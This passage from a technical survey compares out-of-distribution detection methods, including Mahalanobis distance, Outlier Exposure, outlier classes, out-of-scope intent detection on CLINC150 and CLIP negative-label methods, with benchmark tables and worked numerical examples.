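where F(x) is the feature vector of the new image, $\mu_k$ is the average feature vector of the class and Σ is the covariance matrix, which describes how features vary within classes. The detector rejects the image if even the smallest of these distances is too large. Dividing by the covariance makes a deviation count for more in directions where familiar images vary little. Suppose features have a standard deviation of 1 in one direction and 5 in another, with no correlation between the two. An image 4 units from the average in the first direction has a distance of 4, while one 10 units away in the second has a distance of only 2.

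The original version, which Kimin Lee and colleagues introduced in 2018, makes some use of outliers. It combines distances from several layers of the network and adds a small change to the input, which requires choosing the layer weights and the size of that change. Bitterwolf and colleagues chose them using OpenImages. The detector's average FPR95 was 36.7% on CIFAR-10 and 53.9% on CIFAR-100, better than a plain classifier but well behind the methods that trained on outliers. However, it accepted 57.2% of CIFAR-100 photographs, only about three points more than Outlier Exposure.

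Thulasidasan and colleagues found a similar ranking of methods on easier tests. With CIFAR-100 as the known data, the outlier class had a false-alarm rate of 7.1% on LSUN scenes, against 43.4% for a Mahalanobis detector not tuned on the test outliers. They also compared the outlier class with seven methods that estimate uncertainty without outliers. The best of these on Places365 scenes, an ensemble of five networks, had a false-alarm rate of 46.6%, against 29.6% for the outlier class.

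### Standings in 2026

Detectors that use no outliers have improved since then, and how they rank now depends on the dataset. *AOE*, which lets outliers keep some resemblance to known classes, includes results on OpenOOD v1.5, a benchmark with fixed datasets and training rules. "Near" outliers resemble the known classes and "far" ones don't. T2FNorm uses no outliers and rescales feature vectors to a common length during training. OCL, designed for datasets where some classes are rare, adds an outlier class and a calibration step. ImageNet-200 has 200 of the thousand ImageNet classes, and the remaining 800 supply the training outliers. The table gives FPR95, and all the networks are ResNet-18s.

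| Method | CIFAR-10: near | CIFAR-10: far | CIFAR-100: near | CIFAR-100: far | ImageNet-200: near | ImageNet-200: far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax | 48.2% | 31.7% | 54.8% | 58.7% | 54.8% | 35.4% |
| T2FNorm | 26.5% | 12.8% | 58.5% | 51.3% | 55.7% | 25.3% |
| Outlier Exposure | 19.8% | 13.1% | 30.7% | 54.8% | 52.6% | 35.2% |
| OCL (outlier class) | 22.6% | 14.4% | 30.5% | 51.1% | 51.6% | 34.3% |
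| AOE | 17.4% | 10.6% | 30.1% | 46.1% | 50.8% | 33.1% |

The outlier class and Outlier Exposure are close again, and neither is ahead throughout. Training on outliers seems to help most with near outliers on the CIFAR sets, but those columns are also averages. On CIFAR-100, the 30.7% for Outlier Exposure combines 61.3% on CIFAR-10 photographs with 0.2% on Tiny ImageNet, a set of small ImageNet photographs. On CIFAR-10, the corresponding figures are 36.7% and 3.0%. The training outliers were other classes from Tiny ImageNet, so the Tiny ImageNet test mostly measures whether the network recognizes pictures from a source it has already learned to reject.

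On ImageNet-200 the benefit almost disappears. Outlier Exposure accepted about as many far outliers as the maximum-softmax baseline, while T2FNorm, which was trained without outliers, accepted ten percentage points fewer. The known classes and the training outliers both come from ImageNet, which removes the easy differences in style between them. This should force the network to learn about content, but the number and variety of outliers may also make the task much harder.

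Shen, Fang and colleagues (2026) compared newer distance-based detectors with methods that train on outliers in *Subspace Learning with Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection*. One of the distance-based detectors, Mahalanobis++, scales all feature vectors to the same length before measuring distances. Their own method, RecOE, learns two sets of directions in feature space, one for known images and one for training outliers, and compares how well each set can reconstruct a new image's features. The comparison didn't include an outlier class. The table gives average FPR95.

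| Method | Uses training outliers | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet-1K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax | No | 52.2% | 75.2% |
| Mahalanobis | No | 36.3% | 83.4% |
| Mahalanobis++ | No | 19.6% | 49.5% |
| Outlier Exposure | Yes | 13.8% | 61.9% |
| RecOE | Yes | 4.4% | 36.3% |

Outlier Exposure does better than Mahalanobis++ on CIFAR-10 but 12 points worse on the full ImageNet, where the original Mahalanobis detector does worse than maximum softmax. A detector related to virtual-logit matching also does better than Outlier Exposure on ImageNet, with 48.6%. So when the known classes are many and varied, a good distance score may help more than standard Outlier Exposure.

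RecOE's lead over Mahalanobis++ on ImageNet comes from near outliers. It accepted 41.2% of them, while Mahalanobis++ accepted 71.2%. On far outliers, Mahalanobis++ was slightly better, accepting 27.9% against RecOE's 31.5%. RecOE's advantage also depends on which outliers are available for training. When Shen and colleagues took both the known classes and the training outliers from ImageNet-1K, RecOE had a better FPR95 than Outlier Exposure (63.6% against 69.2%) but a worse AUROC (0.808 against 0.858).

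The ImageNet comparison isn't entirely fair to the detectors that don't use outliers. They ran on a classifier with 68.7% accuracy, while the extra training for Outlier Exposure and RecOE raised accuracy to about 76%. Shen and colleagues also tested a version of RecOE that left the original classifier unchanged and used the outliers only to learn the two sets of directions. Its FPR95 was 46.8%, less than three points better than Mahalanobis++ on the same network. Most of RecOE's advantage therefore came from retraining the network, which changed its features as well as its accuracy.

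## Outlier classes in text and vision-language models

Many of the test photographs in these comparisons differed from the known images in style as well as subject. Outliers are harder to detect in text, because people ask a digital assistant for things it can't do in the same words and tone as for things it can. Larson, Mahendran and colleagues (2019) built a dataset around this problem, later called CLINC150, and described it in *An Evaluation Dataset for Intent Classification and Out-of-Scope Prediction*.

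### Requests an assistant can't serve

An assistant's classifier assigns each request to an intent, an action that the assistant can carry out. The CLINC150 dataset has 150 intents in ten domains, such as banking, travel and cooking. Each intent has 100 requests for training, 20 for validation and 30 for testing. Another 1,200 requests, 1,000 of them for testing, match none of the intents. For example, a request to text "mom" matches an intent, but a request to create a contact called "mom" does not.

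Crowd workers wrote all the requests. They wrote some of the out-of-scope ones by mistake, while trying to write a request for one of the intents. Others came from prompts on topics from sites such as Quora and Wikipedia, but only about 69% of the responses to these prompts were out of scope. Someone who knew all 150 intents had to check them, so good training outliers take a lot of work to collect.

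Larson and colleagues tested three approaches:

1. Add an outlier class, the 151st, and train it on out-of-scope requests.
2. Train on the 150 intents only, and reject a request if the classifier's confidence is below a threshold.
3. Train a separate binary classifier to decide whether a request is in scope, and pass only the accepted requests to the intent classifier.

To better balance the binary classifier's training data, they either cut the in-scope examples to 1,000 requests or added 14,750 Wikipedia sentences to the outliers. The table gives in-scope accuracy and out-of-scope recall, which is the share of out-of-scope requests that the system rejected. BERT is a language model that they fine-tuned on the requests. The support vector machine (SVM) used only word counts.

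| Approach | Out-of-scope training requests | BERT: accuracy | BERT: recall | SVM: accuracy | SVM: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier class | 100 | 96.9% | 40.3% | 91.0% | 14.5% |
| Outlier class | 250 | 96.7% | 59.2% | 90.1% | 29.8% |
| Confidence threshold | None | 96.2% | 52.3% | 88.2% | 18.0% |
| Binary classifier, less in-scope data | 250 | 94.4% | 46.5% | 88.4% | 32.2% |
| Binary classifier, Wikipedia added | 250 | 96.0% | 40.4% | 89.3% | 37.7% |

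An outlier class in the open-source toolkit Rasa had the highest recall of any system, 66.0%. For BERT, the threshold did better than an outlier class trained on 100 examples but worse than one trained on 250.

### Why recall stayed low

Part of the cause is that out-of-scope requests made up under 1% of the training data but 18% of the test data. In a perfectly fitted network, correcting for this difference would add about 3.5 to the outlier logit, and the classifier would reject far more requests.

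The number of different outliers seems to have mattered more, though. Larson and colleagues doubled the odds of the outlier class by halving the in-scope training data, but BERT's recall only rose from 40.3% to 40.9%. Increasing the outliers from 100 to 250 changed the odds by a similar factor and raised recall to 59.2%. All seven classifiers gained more from the extra outliers than from the smaller in-scope set. Out-of-scope requests have no topic in common, so 100 examples leave most of the possibilities uncovered.

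Adding Wikipedia sentences didn't fill this gap for BERT. These sentences look nothing like requests to an assistant, so they were probably too easy to reject, like the photographs that Dhamija and colleagues used as outliers for a digit classifier.

The threshold may have been too lenient. Larson and colleagues chose the value with the best validation score over all the intents, counting "out of scope" as an additional intent. If that score was plain accuracy, falsely rejecting 10 of the 3,000 in-scope requests, about 0.3%, would have canceled the gain from catching 10 more of the 100 out-of-scope ones. They also argue that missing an out-of-scope request is the worse mistake, since the user gets a completely wrong response, while a false rejection only prompts the user to try again. A threshold chosen to give missed out-of-scope requests more weight would have rejected more requests.

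### An extra label in the prompt

A large language model can do this task without any training examples. *Intent Recognition and Out-of-Scope Detection using LLMs in Multi-party Conversations* (2025) describes a prompt that lists the intents and defines an out-of-scope label, which serves as the outlier class. The model then chooses from these labels.

In *When Do LLMs Replace Fine-Tuned NLU?*, Rodrigues and Vas (2026) tested Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, on CLINC150. Claude rejected 85.6% of out-of-scope requests. RoBERTa, a later version of BERT, rejected 58.1% after fine-tuning on the data with 250 outliers, almost the same share as BERT's outlier class in 2019. Claude was less accurate on in-scope requests, at 89.2% compared with 96.0% for RoBERTa. Over the whole test set, their accuracy was nearly equal, at 88.5% for Claude and 89.1% for RoBERTa.

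The gap in recall overstates Claude's advantage, because Claude also wrongly rejected more in-scope requests. The models' F1 scores, which combine recall with precision, imply that Claude rejected about 160 of the 4,500 in-scope requests and RoBERTa about 11. Raising RoBERTa's outlier logit until it rejected as many in-scope requests as Claude would have increased its recall, but Rodrigues and Vas don't report this test. They also tested only one large language model, and a stronger one may well do better.

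The prompt's clearest advantage is that an engineer can edit it. Rodrigues and Vas divided the intents into two sets of 75 and trained RoBERTa on one set. RoBERTa misclassified every request from the other set because it had no outputs for those intents. When given the relevant list of intents, Claude was about 94% accurate on both sets. But its median response time was 981 milliseconds, compared with 2.4 for RoBERTa.

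Models that write summaries or translations have no list of classes to extend with an outlier class. For these models, *AP-OOD* (Hofmann, Huber and colleagues, 2026) measures how far a text's internal features lie from those of the training data. The method can be trained with or without examples of outliers.

### Choosing words for what a picture might be instead

Image classifiers can also take their labels from text. CLIP scores how well an image matches a caption by turning both into vectors and measuring the cosine of the angle between them. To classify a photograph, it compares the image with captions such as "a photo of a cat" and "a photo of a dog", so adding a class requires only another caption. Each cosine, divided by a small constant called the temperature, serves as a logit.

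Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Label Guided OOD Detection with Pretrained Vision-Language Models*, used this to build an outlier class out of thousands of words. Their method, NegLabel, works as follows:

1. Take the nouns and adjectives in WordNet, a large database of English words.
2. Use CLIP's text encoder to turn each word and each known label into a vector.
3. Measure the distance from each word to every known label, and record the 5th percentile of these distances.
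4. Keep the 10,000 words for which this value is largest. These are the negative words.
5. Compare each new image with the known labels and the negative words, and compute the known labels' share of the total.

With K known labels and M negative words, the score is

$$S(x) = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{K} e^{\cos(h,\, e_i)/\tau}}{\sum_{i=1}^{K} e^{\cos(h,\, e_i)/\tau} + \sum_{j=1}^{M} e^{\cos(h,\, \tilde{e}_j)/\tau}}$$

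where h is the image's vector, $e_i$ and $\tilde{e}_j$ are the vectors of the known labels and negative words, and the temperature τ is 0.01. A low score means that the image is probably an outlier. This is the K+1 softmax with 10,000 reject outputs in place of one, and S is the total probability of the known classes.

Suppose a photograph of a truck has cosines of 0.18 with "cat", 0.17 with "dog" and 0.16 with "horse". Softmax over these three labels gives "cat" a probability of 66.5%. If the negative words include "lorry", with a cosine of 0.28, its softmax weight is about 15,000 times that of the three known labels combined, and S is almost zero.

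Ten thousand negative words can also lower S for an image that matches a known label, because their small contributions add up. If a photograph of a cat has a cosine of 0.28 with "cat" and 0.19 with every negative word, S is only 0.45, although no negative word comes close to fitting. Jiang and colleagues therefore divide the words into 100 groups, compute S for each group and average the results, which gives 0.99 in this example. Grouping also means that one mistaken match can lower the average by at most 0.01. The same limit applies to a correct match such as "lorry", so the method works best when many words fit an outlier better than the known labels do.

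Jiang and colleagues use a simplified detector, which counts how many negative words match an image, to explain why using many words helps. Suppose each word matches a known image with a probability of 1% and an outlier with a probability of 2%, and all matches are independent. With 1,000 words, a detector that accepts 95% of known images also accepts about 14% of outliers. With 10,000 words, it accepts practically none.

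Real words are less helpful, because a longer list has to include words closer to the known labels. With ImageNet's 1,000 classes as the known labels, average FPR95 fell from 36.1% with 1,000 words to 25.4% with 10,000, then rose to 31.7% with 50,000. Choosing 10,000 words at random gave 34.7%, so much of the benefit comes from the selection step.

### Learning what "no" means

An engineer could compare an image with captions such as "a photo without a cat" instead of listing what else it might show. This fails with ordinary CLIP, which hardly distinguishes such captions from their opposites. In *CLIPN for Zero-Shot OOD Detection*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) trained a second copy of the text encoder to handle the negation.

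They trained the new encoder on CC-3M, a public collection of images and captions. The encoder learns that the "no" version of a caption is wrong for that caption's own image and right for other images. A second loss pushes each caption away from its "no" version. Training also replaces the word "without" with 16 adjustable vectors, so the final "no" prompt isn't ordinary English.

For each class k, CLIPN computes the usual softmax probability $p_k$ and the probability $p_k^{\text{no}}$ that the "no" caption fits better than the ordinary one. The probability of the outlier class is then

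$$p_{K+1} = 1 - \sum_{k=1}^{K} \left(1 - p_k^{\text{no}}\right) p_k$$

and CLIPN rejects the image if this is higher than every $p_k$. The cat and truck from the first worked example both have softmax probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. If the truck's "no" probability is 0.9 for every class, its outlier probability is 0.9, and CLIPN rejects it. If the cat's is 0.1 for "cat" and 0.9 for the other two, its outlier probability is 0.37, and CLIPN accepts it.

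CLIPN doesn't require guessing which outliers will turn up, but it requires extra training. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection and Beyond in Vision Language Model Era* (2024), a survey, notes that this training is resource-intensive, but that the resulting model works across many domains without further training.

### Results on ImageNet

The table gives FPR95 with ImageNet's 1,000 classes as the known labels. MCM is the maximum-softmax baseline applied to CLIP.

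| Method | iNaturalist (plants) | SUN (scenes) | Places (scenes) | Textures | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCM | 32.2% | 38.8% | 46.2% | 58.5% | 43.9% |
| CLIPN | 23.9% | 26.2% | 33.5% | 40.8% | 31.1% |
| NegLabel | 1.9% | 20.5% | 35.6% | 43.6% | 25.4% |

NegLabel's lead over CLIPN comes mostly from the plant set. On the other three sets, NegLabel averages 33.2% and CLIPN 33.5%. WordNet contains many plant names, which probably explains NegLabel's 1.9% on the plant set. *Debiased Negative Mining Improves Out-of-distribution Detection with Pre-trained Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that NegLabel averages 23.8% with a larger version of CLIP and higher-resolution images, only a small improvement.

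Some of these test sets also contain many images that belong to ImageNet classes. *NegRefine* (Ansari, Wang and Xiong, 2025) cites an earlier check of 400 images per dataset, in which 59.5% of the Places images and 25.6% of the Textures images belonged to an ImageNet class. The paper's own check of SUN found 26.2%. A perfect detector would accept all of these images, so a low FPR95 on Places partly reflects ImageNet-class images that were wrongly rejected.

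Ansari and colleagues therefore used cleaner test sets, including NINCO, whose images people had checked individually. The table compares average FPR95 on the older and cleaner sets. CSP, a 2024 successor to NegLabel, adds broad negative labels by joining adjectives to general nouns, as in "pinnate-leaved item".

| Method | Four older sets | Four cleaner sets | NINCO alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCM | 43.9% | 52.6% | 79.3% |
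| CLIPN | 31.1% | 39.4% | 66.5% |
| NegLabel | 25.4% | 35.1% | 68.7% |
| CSP | 17.5% | 34.5% | 68.7% |
| NegRefine | Not tested | 30.1% | 62.0% |

CSP's lead of eight points over NegLabel almost disappears on the cleaner sets, and CLIPN does better than both on NINCO.

### When a negative word fits a known image

NegLabel can select words that describe a known class. With 1,000 labels, the 5th percentile of a word's distances to them is roughly the fiftieth smallest, so a word can be very close to one label and still count as distant.

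Ansari and colleagues found several such words in CSP's list. One photograph of a daisy had a cosine similarity of 0.319 with the correct label, "daisy", and 0.348 with the negative label "blue-eyed african daisy". At a temperature of 0.01, this difference gives the negative label 18 times the weight, and CSP rejected the photograph. CLIP tends to give specific names higher scores than general ones, so a subcategory often outscores its parent class. A place name can also outscore the correct label, as when a photograph of a beach matched "costa rica" better than "beach".

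Such mistakes also raise FPR95, because the threshold has to be lower to accept enough known images.

To remedy this, NegRefine asks a language model whether each negative word is a proper noun or a subcategory of one of the ten known labels most similar to it, and drops the words that are. This filtering removed 1,749 proper nouns and 307 subcategories, about a quarter of the list, and lowered CSP's average FPR95 on the cleaner sets from 34.5% to 31.9%.

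Filtering can't help when both labels are right. A photograph of a bee on a tickseed sunflower matched "tickseed sunflower" better than "bee". NegRefine also compares the image with the two labels combined. The cosine similarity rose from 0.319 for the flower alone to 0.344 for "bee and tickseed sunflower", which is evidence that the bee is there. Together, the filter and a term for this increase brought the average down to 30.1%.

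*Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses images to select the words instead. Its method, InterNeg, averages the vectors of 16 training images for each known class. It keeps a word only if, for every class, the word is further from that average than the class's own name is. A word that fits the daisy images better than "daisy" does would be rejected. But the new selection rule lowered NegLabel's average on the older sets only from 25.4% to 24.1%.

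InterNeg's final figure of 14.0% comes mainly from learning during the test. When an image scores very low, InterNeg searches for a matching text vector and adds it to the negative words. The same procedure reached 14.8% with NegLabel's original words. The detector is in effect collecting training outliers from the test set, so comparing it with a fixed list is unfair. It could also learn from known images it has wrongly rejected. However, it still beat AdaNeg, an earlier method that learns during the test, when known images outnumbered outliers by 1,000 to one.

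*TTL* (Ye, Liao and colleagues, 2026) drops the external word list and learns text for outliers entirely from unlabelled test images. *TINS* (2026) combines InterNeg's image-based word selection with learning during testing, and *NegAS* (2026) applies negative words to object detectors.

### Words close to the known classes

NegLabel uses words far from the known labels, but the hardest outliers to detect are close to them. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) collects 655 such images from ImageNet's validation set. Each has an ImageNet label but shows no ImageNet class. One labelled "electric ray", for example, shows a Denison barb, a different fish. These images had all passed the original human check, so they are ones that people can confuse with ImageNet classes.

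Rozumnyi and colleagues tested eight vision-language models on them. Average FPR95 was 77.8% when each model used its best scoring method without negative words, and 74.6% with distant words from WordNet as negatives. They also asked a language model for 20 close relatives of each known class, such as similar breeds or species, and removed any that were known classes. With these roughly 19,600 names as negatives, the average fell to 58.6%. Adding the WordNet words didn't change this average, but the combined list did better than either part on NINCO, where the outliers are more varied.

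The best model using the close relatives still accepted 51.3% of the outliers, compared with 64.4% for the best of the ordinary ImageNet classifiers that Rozumnyi and colleagues tried with 21 detection scores.

When they used the correct names of the outliers as the negative words, the average fell to 13.8%. CLIP-like models can therefore distinguish most of these images from the known classes when given the right names. Rozumnyi and colleagues conclude that the word lists cover too little. The size of the lists may also contribute, because 19,600 words have many more chances than the 522 correct names to match a known image by mistake.
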